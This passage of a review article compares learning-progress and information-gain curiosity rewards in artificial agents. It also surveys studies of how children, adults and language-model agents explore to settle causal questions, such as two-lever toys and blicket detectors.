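Expected information gain is a forecast, whereas learning progress measures improvement that has already happened. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) defines true learning progress as how much better the agent would become with further practice. The agent cannot know this, so the paper uses the agent's past improvement instead. *Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress* (2019), which measures progress by the agent's score on its task, also has to use a substitute.

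In simple cases there is an exact relation between the two rewards. Let the error be the agent's surprise, −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, then on average, by its own probabilities,

expected surprise = noise + expected information gain

The noise is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the right explanation. This is the earlier formula for mutual information, rearranged. If the noise is the same in both windows, it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

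expected learning progress = average expected gain in the earlier window − average expected gain in the recent one

Learning progress therefore measures how fast the information gained from each try is falling. Both rewards are zero for a solved problem and for noise with known odds, and both are positive when each try teaches less than the last. They differ when the gain is steady. If a lever's reliability keeps drifting, every pull may bring the same amount of new information, and the agent's average surprise stays level. Its learning progress is then zero, even though the agent keeps learning.

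Hou and colleagues prove a looser relation for their own version of learning progress. Their reward is the average error the old model was expected to make on some data, minus the error of the updated model, both on a logarithmic scale. Under their assumptions, the information gain is at most a constant times this reward, and one is zero exactly when the other is. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which overstates the result, because an upper limit on the gain does not imply that a larger reward means a larger gain. The proof also assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere, and they say the case without this assumption is hard to analyze.

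VIME can be seen as a Bayesian form of learning progress, because it rewards the agent after each observation for how much its model has just changed. But a run of unlucky results can pull a correct belief away from the truth, and VIME then rewards the agent for a change that makes its predictions worse. Linke and colleagues therefore put learning progress, which is a fall in error, in a separate category from Bayesian surprise, which is an "amount of learning".

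The guarantee that Viteri and colleagues prove for information gain does not extend to every reward for improvement. They examine compression progress, which an agent earns when an update lets it describe its whole history more briefly. In their two-button example, one policy earns the highest possible total reward but explores worse than another. This result holds when the designer fixes the way of describing histories before choosing the set of possible worlds. They leave open whether it also holds for an agent that knows the set.

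### A lever, a lamp and a sealed link

Suppose an agent can choose among three activities:

- It can pull a lever that turns on a light with some fixed but unknown probability. The agent starts out thinking that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
- It can watch a lamp that it knows to be on half the time, at random.
- It can watch two bulbs behind glass that always go on and off together, once a second. Either the first bulb controls the second or the second controls the first. The agent thinks these equally likely and cannot touch either bulb.

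The table gives each reward in bits, with surprise as the error and windows of five tries. The figures for the lever are averages.

| Activity | Entropy level at the start | Expected gain, first try | Expected gain, eleventh try | Learning progress after ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 3.32 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed link | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lever's entropy level depends on how finely the agent divides the possible probabilities. Ten equal bands give 3.32 bits, and a hundred would give 6.64. Neither of the other rewards requires choosing a number of bands. An agent rewarded for the entropy level would pull the lever until it knew the probability fairly well, then watch the bulbs forever.

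Expected gain and learning progress both avoid that trap. Watching the bulbs can't show the agent which controls which, so the expected gain is zero. The agent also predicts the bulbs perfectly, so it has no errors to reduce and its learning progress is zero.

Expected gain is higher for the lever than for the lamp even before the first pull, but learning progress can't be calculated until both windows are full, which takes ten pulls. By then the agent has learned, on average, 1.23 bits about the lever, and the next pull would add only 0.06. During the first ten tries of each activity, the agent needs some other reason to choose the lever over the lamp, such as a rule that it must try everything.

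### Noise, forgetting and change

The lamp's learning progress is zero on every try only because the lamp is on exactly half the time, which makes each observation equally surprising. Suppose the lamp is on four times in five, and the agent knows this. Seeing it on then gives 0.32 bits of surprise, and seeing it off gives 2.32. With windows of five, learning progress still averages zero, but chance moves it up and down by about 0.5 bits, five times the lever's real progress. Some methods use the absolute value of learning progress, so they would reward the lamp with about 0.38 bits on average forever.

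Longer windows don't help much here. With 500 tries in each window, the lamp's fluctuations shrink to about 0.05 bits, but the agent's progress on the lever shrinks to 0.007 bits because it did most of its learning at the start of the first window.

A better solution is to keep an old copy of the model and compare its prediction error with the current model's on the same observation. If both give the lamp a 4/5 chance of being on, their errors are equal whether it turns out to be on or off, so the reward is exactly zero. This version also rewards the agent for following a drifting lever, because the current model tracks the drift more closely than the old copy does. How learning progress is measured can therefore matter as much as the choice between learning progress and information gain.

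A neural network may forget an old skill while it practices a new one. Learning progress on the old skill is then negative, which discourages the agent from returning to it. Gaven and colleagues take the absolute value of learning progress, so that forgetting a skill gives the agent a reason to practice it again. But the agent can then earn rewards by forgetting and relearning the same thing. It could not do this with signed learning progress if the designer always measured errors on the same test questions, because the rewards would add up to the starting error minus the final error, just as rewards for entropy reduction add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy.

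An ideal Bayesian agent doesn't forget, but it may fail to notice that the world has changed. If it assumes that wiring is permanent, it has no reason to return to a box it has solved. If its model allows for change, it can decide to check the box again before it sees any errors. Suppose a lever works every time until it breaks for good, and has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. After 50 steps without checking, the agent gives the lever a 61% chance of still working, so one pull would provide an expected 0.97 bits of information. An agent rewarded for learning progress wouldn't be prompted to check, since it has recorded no new errors. It depends on occasional random returns, like those of the robot on the play mat.

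### Which activity, or which experiment?

In the two-lever box, an agent that has only ever pulled both levers together predicts the light perfectly, so its learning progress is zero and there seems to be nothing left to learn. But it still has 2 bits of uncertainty about which of the four explanations is correct, and pulling lever A alone would reduce that by an expected 1 bit.

A designer could treat "pull A alone" as a separate activity with its own record. This record starts empty, so something else has to get the agent to try the activity. The agent learns everything it can from the experiment on the first pull. With windows of five, it has to waste nine more pulls before learning progress becomes 0.2 bits and rewards it for what it learned from the first. Learning progress returns to zero on the eleventh pull.

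Learning progress is a poor guide to causal questions that one well-chosen test can settle. It also measures improvement in prediction, not causal knowledge. An agent that learned to predict one light bulb's state from another's would be rewarded for its progress, even if it never found out which bulb caused the other to light. Learning progress is better suited to skills that improve gradually, such as grasping, where an agent needs to know which activity to practice and would struggle to list the rival hypotheses.

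Learning progress has an advantage when the true explanation is missing from the agent's hypotheses. In the earlier example, the light ran on a timer, and the agent became falsely certain about lever A. A record of its prediction errors would reveal the mistake, because the light would keep failing to follow the lever. But the agent would be rewarded for learning progress only if its predictions improved. A flexible predictor that could learn the timer's rhythm would improve and earn the reward, while one that could represent only levers would keep making the same errors and earn nothing.

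The other advantage of rewarding learning progress is that it takes less computation. For five on-off variables, finding the exact gain of every intervention took about 30 million calculations, whereas a windowed record needs only 2w numbers per activity. The version with an old copy of the model needs a second network. Both versions take little computation, but if there are too many activities, the agent can't try each one often enough to fill its windows.

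### Fourteen rewards and a drifting target

Linke and colleagues compared rewarding learning progress with rewarding surprise and changes in belief. At each step, their agent chose one of four numbers to sample, and a separate predictor for each number estimated its average. One number was constant, two were noisy around a fixed average, and one drifted. The aim was to keep the error low across all four predictors. A sensible agent would sample all four numbers at first, then mostly the drifting one, because it is the only one about which there is always more to learn.

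Their version of learning progress was the absolute difference between the average squared errors in two overlapping windows. With simple predictors, which always corrected a fixed fraction of the latest error, this measure led to sensible behavior in only one of 12 window settings. That setting used windows of 1,000 errors, so the agent received no reward for the first 1,000 steps. Bayesian surprise also did badly with these predictors, because they never stop adjusting to noise.

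The researchers then used predictors that learn more slowly when their errors keep changing sign, which suggests noise, and keep learning quickly when the errors have the same sign. The table gives the average error for five of the rewards, each at its best settings.

| Reward | Average error |
|---|---|
| Size of the change in the estimate | 0.108 |
| Recent average error, relative to its usual spread | 0.109 |
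| Change in the variance of the estimate | 0.110 |
| Learning progress | 0.124 |
| Squared error | 0.292 |

When rewarded for learning progress, the agent sampled all four numbers almost equally, and no window setting fixed this. This is probably because, as with the drifting lever above, a steady error means almost no progress. In the first set of tests, slowing the predictors down made the agent prefer the drifting number but also made its predictions much worse. The agent again sampled evenly when the researchers swapped the roles of the four numbers partway through a run.

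The best reward in the table is closely related to Bayesian surprise. If an agent's belief is a bell curve of fixed width, its Bayesian surprise is proportional to the square of the change in its estimate. But in a harder test with eight numbers, one of which made large jumps, the agent rewarded for an approximate Bayesian surprise ended up sampling the jumping number nearly all the time and did worse than an agent that sampled evenly. Linke and colleagues attribute this to their formula's assumption that all the numbers followed bell curves. Rewarding the change in the estimate, which doesn't require that assumption, gave the lowest error.

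These results are evidence against learning progress measured with windows in a world that keeps changing. They are weaker evidence about expected information gain, because none of the 14 rewards was an information gain calculated before acting.

### A robot that chooses where to look

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, compared an old and a new copy of the model instead of two windows. A simulated robot stood in the middle of a room and could only turn. Each quarter of the room had spheres that behaved in one way, and the robot could see the spheres in at most one quarter at a time. Some spheres stayed still, some moved back and forth, and some moved at random. Others behaved like animals or people, such as one that chased another sphere and one that played peekaboo by hiding when the robot stared at it.

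The robot's reward was the old model's error minus the new model's error on the same observations. An obvious choice for the old model is the one from δ updates ago, but this means storing every version in between, and Kim and colleagues found more than three impractical. Their alternative, γ-Progress, keeps one old model and moves its weights slightly towards the new one after each update:

θ_old ← γ · θ_old + (1 − γ) · θ_new

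With γ = 0.9995, the old model lags by roughly 2,000 updates. The table compares five rewards over eight lifelike behaviors. The middle columns show performance (the inverse of the model's final error) relative to a robot that turned at random. In the mixed room, the lifelike behavior shared the space with still, regular and random spheres. In the noisy room, the spheres in the other three quarters were all random.

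| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Behaviors for which the robot fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.8 | 13.8 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress since the previous update | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0 of 8 |
| Random network distillation | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4 of 8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8 of 8 |

Rewarding progress since the previous update worked much less well than γ-Progress because two successive models are almost identical. In the mixed room, the robot rewarded this way showed no clear preference for any kind of sphere in seven of the eight cases.

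The result for ensemble disagreement is more surprising. In theory, networks that have seen enough noise should all predict its average and stop disagreeing. Kim and colleagues found that theirs kept disagreeing about the random spheres. They had room for only three networks, and a larger ensemble might have done better. Still, an agent rewarded for estimated epistemic uncertainty can be attracted to noise in practice, even if rewarding the true uncertainty would not have that effect.

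The size of γ-Progress's lead is uncertain. The standard errors are 3.6 in the mixed room and 5.3 in the noisy one, and the published learning curves use only the best five of ten runs. The experiment also doesn't show that learning progress helps an agent discover causal links, because Kim and colleagues told the model in advance which spheres depended on one another, such as a chaser and its target. The model only had to learn how they moved. A version that had to predict all the spheres together did significantly worse.

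### A language model that predicts its own progress

The robot had four things to look at, but an agent with thousands of possible goals can't keep a useful record for each, because it may never try most of them twice. Researchers have usually had an expert sort the goals into groups. Gaven and colleagues instead had a small language model learn to estimate its chance of succeeding at any goal described in words.

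MAGELLAN trains an estimator of the agent's chance of success at each goal, using the agent's recent successes and failures. The learning progress for a goal is the absolute difference between the current estimate and one from an earlier saved version of the estimator. The agent practices goals in proportion to their learning progress, with some random choices. Because the estimator gives similar goals similar estimates, practicing one goal also updates the estimates for goals like it, including ones the agent has never tried.

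The test was a text game in which the agent could pick up objects, grow plants with water, and raise herbivores and then carnivores. The game had 25,000 goals. Four in five were impossible because the scene lacked something they required, and only one in a thousand involved carnivores. The researchers trained the agent eight times with each method, for 500,000 episodes each time.

MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in every category. An agent that kept a separate record for each goal never mastered the carnivores. The table shows how far the estimates were from the agent's real success rate on new goals.

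| Method | Average error | Error on carnivore goals |
|---|---|---|
| MAGELLAN | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Separate record for each goal | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Record for each expert group | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The perfect score of 0.00 is an accident, because that method assumes a success rate of zero for any new goal and its agent never learned to raise carnivores.

The agent with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN. One of its groups contained all the impossible goals, so it could dismiss four-fifths of the goals at once. MAGELLAN again started slowly because its random choices mostly landed on those goals. When the researchers replaced all the goals while the agent was making no progress on any of them, the expert groups again helped it find something learnable sooner. When they did so while the agent was already learning to raise carnivores, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals and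 did about as well as the expert groups.

Hou and colleagues handled noise in a similar way, by training a second network to predict the errors of the previous version of the model. They report that their agent explored more of a noisy 3D maze than agents using rival methods and scored higher on Atari games. Their method also starts slowly, because the reward is zero until the agent has filled its store of past errors.

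### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares learning progress with a reward based on entropy over causal links. Annabi's grid world comes closest, but both scores there, including the one described as learning progress, come from imagined changes in the agent's causal beliefs. The test did not include an agent with a plain record of errors.

A fair comparison would give both agents the same learner and test them on problems like the two-lever box, where an agent can predict perfectly without knowing the cause, and on skills that take long practice.

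## Do children and adults explore to settle causal questions?

Preschoolers are more likely to investigate a toy when they can't tell how it works, and some choose the test that would settle the question. Adults choose better tests than they would by picking at random, but worse ones than a program that calculates expected information gain. It is harder to find out whether an inner reward for information drives any of this behavior.

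### A toy with two levers

Schulz and Bonawitz built a toy like the two-lever box, but with two effects. Pressing the levers made a duck and a straw puppet pop up in the middle, so children could not tell from their positions which lever raised which. The researchers divided the 64 children, who were four or five years old (average four years and nine months), into four groups of 16.

In one group, the child and the experimenter each took a lever and pressed them at the same moment, three times. Children in the other groups also saw that one lever alone raised the duck and the other alone raised the puppet. The experimenter then set out the two-lever toy and a new one with a single lever, told the child to play, and walked out of sight for 60 seconds.

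| What the children had seen | Toy they played with longer | Pressed each lever separately |
|---|---|---|
| Levers pressed only together | familiar | 75% |
| Separate effects, with as many pop-ups as the first group | new | 31% |
| Separate effects, with as many trials as the first group | new | 50% |
| Separate effects, shown by the experimenter | no clear preference | 50% |

If the duck and the puppet each follow one of the four rules that could work the light, there are 16 possible wirings and 4 bits of uncertainty. Pressing each lever alone removes 2 bits, so children who had seen what each lever did separately had nothing left to learn about the wiring.

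The preference for the familiar toy fits both a reward for the entropy level and a reward for expected gain. Only a reward for expected gain favors pressing the levers separately, and the evidence that children did this deliberately is weaker, because the first group spent longer with the toy and a child who presses levers at random will soon press one alone. Schulz and Bonawitz also did not test what the children learned, and most of the children were visitors to a science museum, where exploring is encouraged.

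### Testing one bead at a time

Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, looked for a test that children would rarely perform by accident. They showed 60 preschoolers a machine that lit up and played music when certain beads touched it. One group saw all four sample beads work, while two other groups saw only two of the four work. Every child then saw two new pairs of beads set off the machine, one that could be pulled apart and one that was glued together.

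The informative test was to separate the first pair and try each bead alone. Only 1 of the 20 children who had seen every bead work did this, compared with 9 of 20 and 10 of 20 in the other groups. The groups did not differ in how many kinds of action they tried, so ambiguity did not simply make children's play more varied. A reward for the level of entropy would not explain the difference either, because it would give a child no more reason to separate the beads than to put the pair back on the machine.

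The size of the difference is harder to explain. Suppose a child starts out thinking that any proportion of working beads is equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. Testing one bead from the new pair then has an expected gain of 0.88 bits if two of the four sample beads worked, and 0.54 bits if all four did. The children's behavior differed about tenfold. They may have generalized more confidently from four beads than this calculation does, or the gain may have to be fairly large before children choose testing over other ways of playing.

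In a second experiment, 40 children received only a glued pair. Some stood it on end so that just one bead touched the machine, then turned it over to test the other. Nobody had shown them this, and it had not occurred to the researchers until children did it in a pilot study. Again, 1 of the 20 children who had seen every sample bead work tested both ends, compared with 9 of the 20 who had seen half of them work. The children designed a sensible test of what they believed, although they were wrong about the mechanism, since anything that pressed the platform would have worked while the experimenter's hidden switch was on.

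### Shaking a box until the sound is clear

A child can work out how a toy is wired with a press or two, but some evidence is noisy. In *Children's exploratory play tracks the discriminability of hypotheses*, Siegel, Magid and colleagues (2021) had children guess what was in a box by shaking it. The experimenter showed each child two tubes with different numbers of marbles, then secretly emptied one into the box. The child could shake the box for as long as they liked.

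The researchers estimated how easy it would be to hear the difference between l and m marbles with the formula

d′ = |log l − log m| / σ

where σ represents the noise in the child's hearing. By this measure, 8 marbles are almost five times as easy to tell from 2 as from 6. Across 16 pairs of numbers and 96 children aged four to eight, the average time spent exploring had a correlation of 0.95 with the difficulty of the comparison. It did not depend on how many marbles were actually in the box. The children were therefore comparing what they heard with what they would have heard if the other tube had been emptied into it.

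Children's long shaking times on harder comparisons suggest that they keep going until they are sure enough, not that they find harder questions more rewarding. Every box starts with 1 bit of uncertainty because its two possible answers are equally likely, but each shake reveals less when the comparison is harder. Suppose one shake points to the right answer 90% of the time for an easy pair and 60% of the time for a hard pair. The expected gain from the first shake is then 0.53 bits for the easy pair and 0.03 bits for the hard one. A child who wants to be at least 90% sure needs one shake for the easy pair and, on average, about 25 for the hard one. An agent that chose the largest gain per shake would not keep shaking the hard box if an easier one were nearby.

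Siegel and colleagues also found that children recognize which comparisons are easier. The experimenter shook two boxes that each held a shiny pencil, the prize. The children knew that one box held either a shiny pencil or a plain one, and that the other held either a shiny pencil or a pillow. Both boxes made the same sound, but 13 of 16 children chose to open the one that might have held a pillow, because a pillow would have sounded different.

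### Recognizing ambiguity and choosing a test

A child may investigate an ambiguous toy without being able to say that the evidence is ambiguous. *Developmental Trajectories in Diagnostic Reasoning* (Moeller, Sodian and Sobel, 2022) tested these two abilities separately in 57 children aged three to six, using plastic bricks, only some of which lit up a box.

To test whether children recognized ambiguity, the experimenter put a stick of four glued bricks on the box, which lit up, and asked whether the child could know for sure which bricks worked. Children correctly said they could not know, or admitted being unsure, in 39% of trials. They also gave a correct reason in 22% of trials. Older children did better.

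To test how children choose experiments, the experimenter showed them that a stick made of bricks X and Y lit the box, then asked how to find out whether X worked. They could choose a stick with a new brick in place of X or one with new bricks in place of both. Children chose the first stick, which gave a controlled test, 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With three bricks and three choices, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

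Children who were good at one task were not reliably better at the other. Moeller and colleagues conclude that the two abilities develop independently. But with 57 children, only a correlation of about 0.26 or higher would be statistically significant, so they could have missed a weaker link. The controlled choice also looked more like the original stick, and younger children may have chosen it for that reason.

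A child who wanted information would also have learned little from the test. If half of all bricks work, replacing X with an unknown brick yields an expected gain of only 0.11 bits about X, because the new brick might light the box by itself. Replacing both bricks yields nothing. Trying X alone would yield 0.92 bits, but the glue prevented that. The children in Cook and colleagues' study could isolate a bead, so they could learn much more from a good test.

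Exploration in general seems to become more efficient with age. In *The elaboration of exploratory play* (Pelz and Kidd, 2020), 105 children aged one to twelve played freely with a cooking game on a tablet. Older children discovered more new objects per touch, although age explained less than 5% of the variation. The study did not measure what the children learned about cause and effect.

### How adults investigate a causal system

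Adults can handle systems complex enough that researchers can compare their choices with calculated information gains. Bramley and colleagues used three or four gray circles on a screen, linked by hidden arrows. The links sometimes failed, and circles sometimes came on by themselves. On each test, a participant could fix any circle on or off, leave the others free and watch which ones came on. The participant then drew the arrows they thought were there.

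In one experiment, 120 adults looked for the causal links between circles, with six tests for each three-circle system and eight for each four-circle system. Their tests were more informative than random ones but less informative than those of a simulated learner that always chose the test with the highest expected gain. They identified between about half and three-fifths of the links correctly, depending on the system, compared with a third expected from guessing. An ideal Bayesian learner given the same results would have identified more.

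The simulated learner began by turning on one circle and leaving the rest free, but by the last test it did this less than half the time and often held another circle off as well. People changed their method much less, turning on a single circle in 57% of first tests and 50% of last tests.

Suppose the true graph is the chain X → Y → Z, and the alternative has an extra arrow from X straight to Z. If every link is reliable, turning X on activates Y and Z under either graph, so the expected information gain is zero. Turning X on while holding Y off gains 1 bit, because Z then comes on only if the extra arrow exists. People often didn't try the second test and drew the extra arrow when it wasn't there.

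### One graph at a time

Bramley and colleagues explain such mistakes by supposing that people do not hold probabilities for many graphs. They borrow an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared theorists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, one plank at a time. On this account, a person works as follows:

1. They hold a single causal graph in mind, along with the results they have seen since they last changed it.
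2. After a new result, they reconsider a few arrows one by one, taking the rest of the graph for granted.
3. If the graph changes, they forget the results that led to the change and start collecting again.

A person who works this way should change only a small part of the graph at a time. The table shows the average number of arrows that people and simulated learners changed from one drawing to the next.

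| Learner | Three circles | Four circles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 1.69 |
| Step-by-step revision | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Keeps a graph until surprised, then draws a new one at random by its probability | 0.73 | 1.64 |
| Always draws a new one at random by its probability | 1.47 | 2.94 |
| Guesses | 1.99 | 3.96 |

People revised less than a learner that sampled a new graph each time, but more than the simulated step-by-step learner. Some of the larger changes probably came from inattention, since participants with higher scores made smaller changes. Across three experiments with 370 people, step-by-step revision fitted the drawings best overall, but it was the best fit for only 85 individuals. The best fit was the "until surprised" rule for 102 people and a nearly ideal Bayesian learner for 28.

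Bramley and colleagues apply the same idea to the choice of tests. A person first picks a small question, such as whether X and Y are linked, preferring one they are most uncertain about. They then pick the test with the highest expected gain for that question. In the terms used for artificial agents, they use entropy to choose the question and expected information gain to choose the test. When 111 students explained their tests of one system in their own words, most described a mixture of small questions like these. On the first test they usually wanted to know what one circle could affect, and later they more often asked about a single link.

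If people keep only one causal graph in mind, they have no probability distribution over graphs whose entropy could serve as a reward. They might still find it rewarding to become more confident about one arrow, but the students' confidence ratings for each arrow had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the probabilities that an ideal learner would have assigned. A person rewarded for feeling less uncertain could therefore collect much of that reward without learning much.

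### Turning on the suspected cause

People also tend to test a causal idea by turning on the suspected cause and checking that its effects follow. In Bramley and colleagues' experiment, 120 adults turned on a circle 49% of the time if they believed it had effects, compared with 30% for other circles.

In 2015, Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis called turning on a suspected cause a positive test strategy. According to Bramley and colleagues, participants in that study had to decide between two possible graphs, and often used this strategy even when the result could not help, especially under time pressure. For example, suppose the choice is between the chain X → Y → Z and the fork Y ← X → Z, with reliable links. A positive test turns on X, because X has two effects in both graphs, but Y and Z then respond either way. Turning on Y instead gains the full bit of information, because Z responds only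 in the chain.

Checking the predictions of a single graph can be the most informative test when links are rare or that graph is already very probable. It also takes less thought than comparing graphs, which may be why people rely on it more when they are short of time. Moeller and colleagues describe a similar habit in an earlier study of five- to nine-year-olds, in which the younger children often chose the event that caused the most others.

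### What makes adults curious

Studies of how people test causes don't show which kind of uncertainty made them curious. In *Quantifying Curiosity*, Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo asked people directly about their curiosity. About 100 adults in each of two experiments watched miners dig in one of two mines and find either gold or rocks. In 30% of trials a bandit stole any gold and left rocks, so rocks could mean a poor mine or a theft. After each of 50 outcomes, participants rated how curious they were about whether the bandit had come.

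The researchers calculated several quantities from a Bayesian model of a learner who had seen the same outcomes. The table shows how much of the variation in curiosity each quantity explained by itself.

| Quantity | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the outcome, ignoring the bandit | 15% | 8% |
| Uncertainty about the bandit | 16% | 27% |
| Uncertainty about how good the mine is | 3% | 2% |
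| Expected gain about the mine from learning whether the bandit came | 31% | 22% |

The surprise figures rest on the assumption that people forget about the bandit when they predict gold. When the model's predictions allowed for the bandit, surprise explained only 0.1% of the variation in the first experiment and 5% in the second, where people were less curious after more surprising outcomes.

The second row measures both an entropy level and an expected gain, because learning whether the bandit came would settle that question completely. The last two rows measure them separately, and expected gain predicted curiosity far better than the entropy level did. Together, the two expected gains explained 32.5% of the variation in curiosity in the first experiment, and adding surprise and uncertainty about the mine raised this only to 33%.

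But people could produce much of this pattern just by being more curious about bad outcomes than good ones. If the miners find gold, the bandit cannot have come, so there is nothing left to learn about him and both expected gains are zero. If they find rocks in the first experiment, someone who knows how good the mines are has 0.98 bits of uncertainty about the bandit for the better mine and 0.96 for the worse one. Uncertainty about the bandit therefore depends almost entirely on whether the miners found rocks or gold, and ratings based on greater curiosity about rocks would also have matched both expected gains.

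Children may respond to the uncertainty itself more than adults do. In *What's in the Box?*, Lapidow and Bonawitz (2023) review a study in which curiosity rose with expected learning in both adults and four- to nine-year-olds, but only the children were also more curious when more uncertain. They also cite evidence that seven- to ten-year-olds are more likely than adults to keep seeking information when no ambiguity remains. Expected gain and entropy would both be zero by then, so this looks more like inefficiency than a response to either reward.

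### Information or control?

A child who presses the levers separately may want to know how the toy works or may want to be able to work it. Empowerment, an agent's influence over what it later observes, measures the second:

E = max I(actions; outcomes)

Here I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If each action always has the same result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce.

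An agent can use an action to control something only if the action affects it, and the agent usually has to know about that effect first. An agent that wanted more control would therefore have a reason to look for causal links. It would also have a reason to practice actions that make things happen, and positive tests provide that practice.

With Schulz and Bonawitz's toy, a child who can only press both levers together can produce two results, nothing or both figures, which is 1 bit of control. A child who knows what each lever does can also raise the duck or the puppet alone, which makes four results, or 2 bits. A reward for gaining empowerment therefore predicts that children will try the levers separately, as a reward for information gain does. A reward for the level of empowerment does not fit the behavior of children who already knew what each lever did. They had 2 bits of control over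 the familiar toy and could expect at most 1 bit from a new toy with one lever and one figure, yet two of the three groups preferred the new toy.

A box with one light would better distinguish exploring for information from exploring for control. An agent that can pull both levers already has full control of the light, so learning the wiring adds nothing to its empowerment, even though it removes 2 bits of uncertainty. Similarly, the children in Cook and colleagues' study could already turn the machine on with the pair of beads and off by removing them, yet about half of those with ambiguous evidence tested the beads one at a time. Information gain explains that better than control does, although a child might want to know which bead to keep in case they lost the other.

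### What learning progress would predict

Learning progress alone would not explain why children preferred the familiar toy after one demonstration but not the other. Whether they had seen the levers move only together or separately, the children could already predict the next result, so their prediction errors could not fall further, as with the two-lever box. The beads are a similar case, because every child had seen the new pairs work each time.

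These results are not strong evidence against learning progress as a human motive, because the tasks gave participants almost no way to see their progress. People can notice their own progress only if they repeat an activity and see their mistakes, but Siegel and colleagues did not tell children whether their guesses were right, and Liquin and colleagues' participants never found out whether the bandit had come.

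As with artificial agents, a fairer test would offer both a two-lever toy and a game that takes practice, such as catching a ball in a cup. A child motivated by information gain about the wiring should start with the levers, press each one alone and then lose interest. A child motivated by learning progress should keep returning to the cup as long as their catching improves.

### Evidence for an inner reward

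A match between people's choices and expected information gain doesn't show that information is rewarding in itself. Bramley and colleagues paid their 120 adult participants 10 cents for each correct link at a randomly chosen point in each problem, so their results show how well people look for information when they have another reason to want it. Siegel and colleagues asked children to guess what was in the box. Cook and colleagues offered no prize, but the experimenter said, "I wonder what makes the machine go?" and some children may have taken this as a request to find out. Schulz and Bonawitz only told the children to play, so their study comes closest to measuring curiosity alone.

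In *Do Capuchin Monkeys Diagnose Causal Relations in the Absence of a Direct Reward?*, Edwards, Rottman and colleagues (2014) gave monkeys a machine much like the one with the beads. When the right object touched it, a toy dog lit up and squeaked, and a grape rolled out. The monkeys readily put objects on the machine and learned which ones worked.

The researchers then removed the grapes but left the dog working. The monkeys could still have tested new objects and used what they learned to get food once the grapes returned, but they generally did not test them without prompting. Edwards and colleagues suggest that monkeys learn about causes to get food, whereas humans also value learning about them for its own sake.

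The monkeys may instead have failed to understand what they could learn from the dog. When the experimenter prompted them to try objects without food, they did not seem to learn from the results. If the dog's light and squeak meant nothing to them, testing an object would have given them no information, so even a monkey with a strong inner reward for information would have had no reason to do it.

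Stronger evidence would come from people giving something up to learn. Lapidow and Bonawitz had preschoolers collect marbles by choosing between an open box, whose contents they could see, and a closed one. The children's choices depended on how many marbles they could expect and on whether looking inside the closed box could help them choose later, whereas a child who always wanted to resolve uncertainty would always have picked the closed box. The children therefore seem to value information at least partly because it is useful. But the task tested uncertainty about what was in a box, so it doesn't show how much a child would give up to learn about a cause, such as which lever raises a toy duck.

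## How well do language-model agents choose experiments that settle causal questions?

The machine that lit up for certain beads in Cook and colleagues' study was a version of the blicket detector, which Gopnik and Sobel introduced in 2000. A blicket is any object that can help switch the machine on. In the version that researchers now give to language models, the agent must find out which objects are blickets and which of two rules the machine follows. Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket switches the machine on. Under a conjunctive rule, it takes several at once, which means all of them in some studies and any two in others.

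This is much like the two-lever box, but with more levers. A line of text can describe each test and its result, so an agent can take part without vision.

### Children, trained agents and GPT-3

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave 85 four- and five-year-olds an on-screen machine with three objects. Under the machine's two possible rules, there were 11 possible explanations, or 3.46 bits of uncertainty if all were equally likely. An ideal learner that planned ahead needed 3.55 tests on average, the fewest possible when each test has two results. A learner that chose each test to maximize immediate information gain needed 3.72.

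The children made about 12 tests. Roughly two-thirds of the children tried the same objects in a different order, and many repeated tests. They seem to have been checking whether order mattered or whether the machine was unreliable, possibilities the ideal learner had ruled out from the start.

Kosoy and colleagues also point out that rewarding an agent for lighting the machine would not make it investigate, because the agent could put every object on the machine at once and never learn which ones mattered.

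In a companion paper, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that reinforcement learners mastered the machines they trained on but did badly on machines held back from training. Another learning program, trained on recordings of random behavior, scored 0.16 out of 3, largely because the recorded agents stopped testing too soon. When the recordings included 15 forced tests, it scored 2.37.

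GPT-3 and PaLM, the two language models in that study, chose no experiments. The researchers described the results to them and asked which objects were blickets. GPT-3 named wrong objects in all four conditions, including some that belonged to other machines. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) sums up the study by stating that neither model could reason about causal structure from observations. This slightly understates PaLM's performance, since PaLM named exactly the right blickets in four of its eight tests.

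### The trouble with "all are needed"

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the task into a text game in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and other models chose their own tests. The models reliably identified disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones, across model families, sizes and prompt wordings. They did worse when there were more objects.

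A second experiment tested inference without exploration. The models read a record in which neither object A nor object B lit the machine alone, but A and C together did. Either C was enough by itself or the machine needed both A and C. Testing C alone would have settled the question, but the record did not include that test and the models could not run it. Earlier records gave some evidence of which kind of rule the machine followed. The models' answers were more like those of adults, who tend to assume that one cause is enough, than those of children.

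GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this bias from their training data. If so, they did not learn every human bias. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares more than 20 models with people on judgments about an effect with two possible causes. Learning that one cause was present should make the other seem less likely, but people adjust too little. Most of the models did not make this error.

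The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues tried was to make the model write down its hypotheses:

1. The model proposes explanations, and the program discards duplicates.
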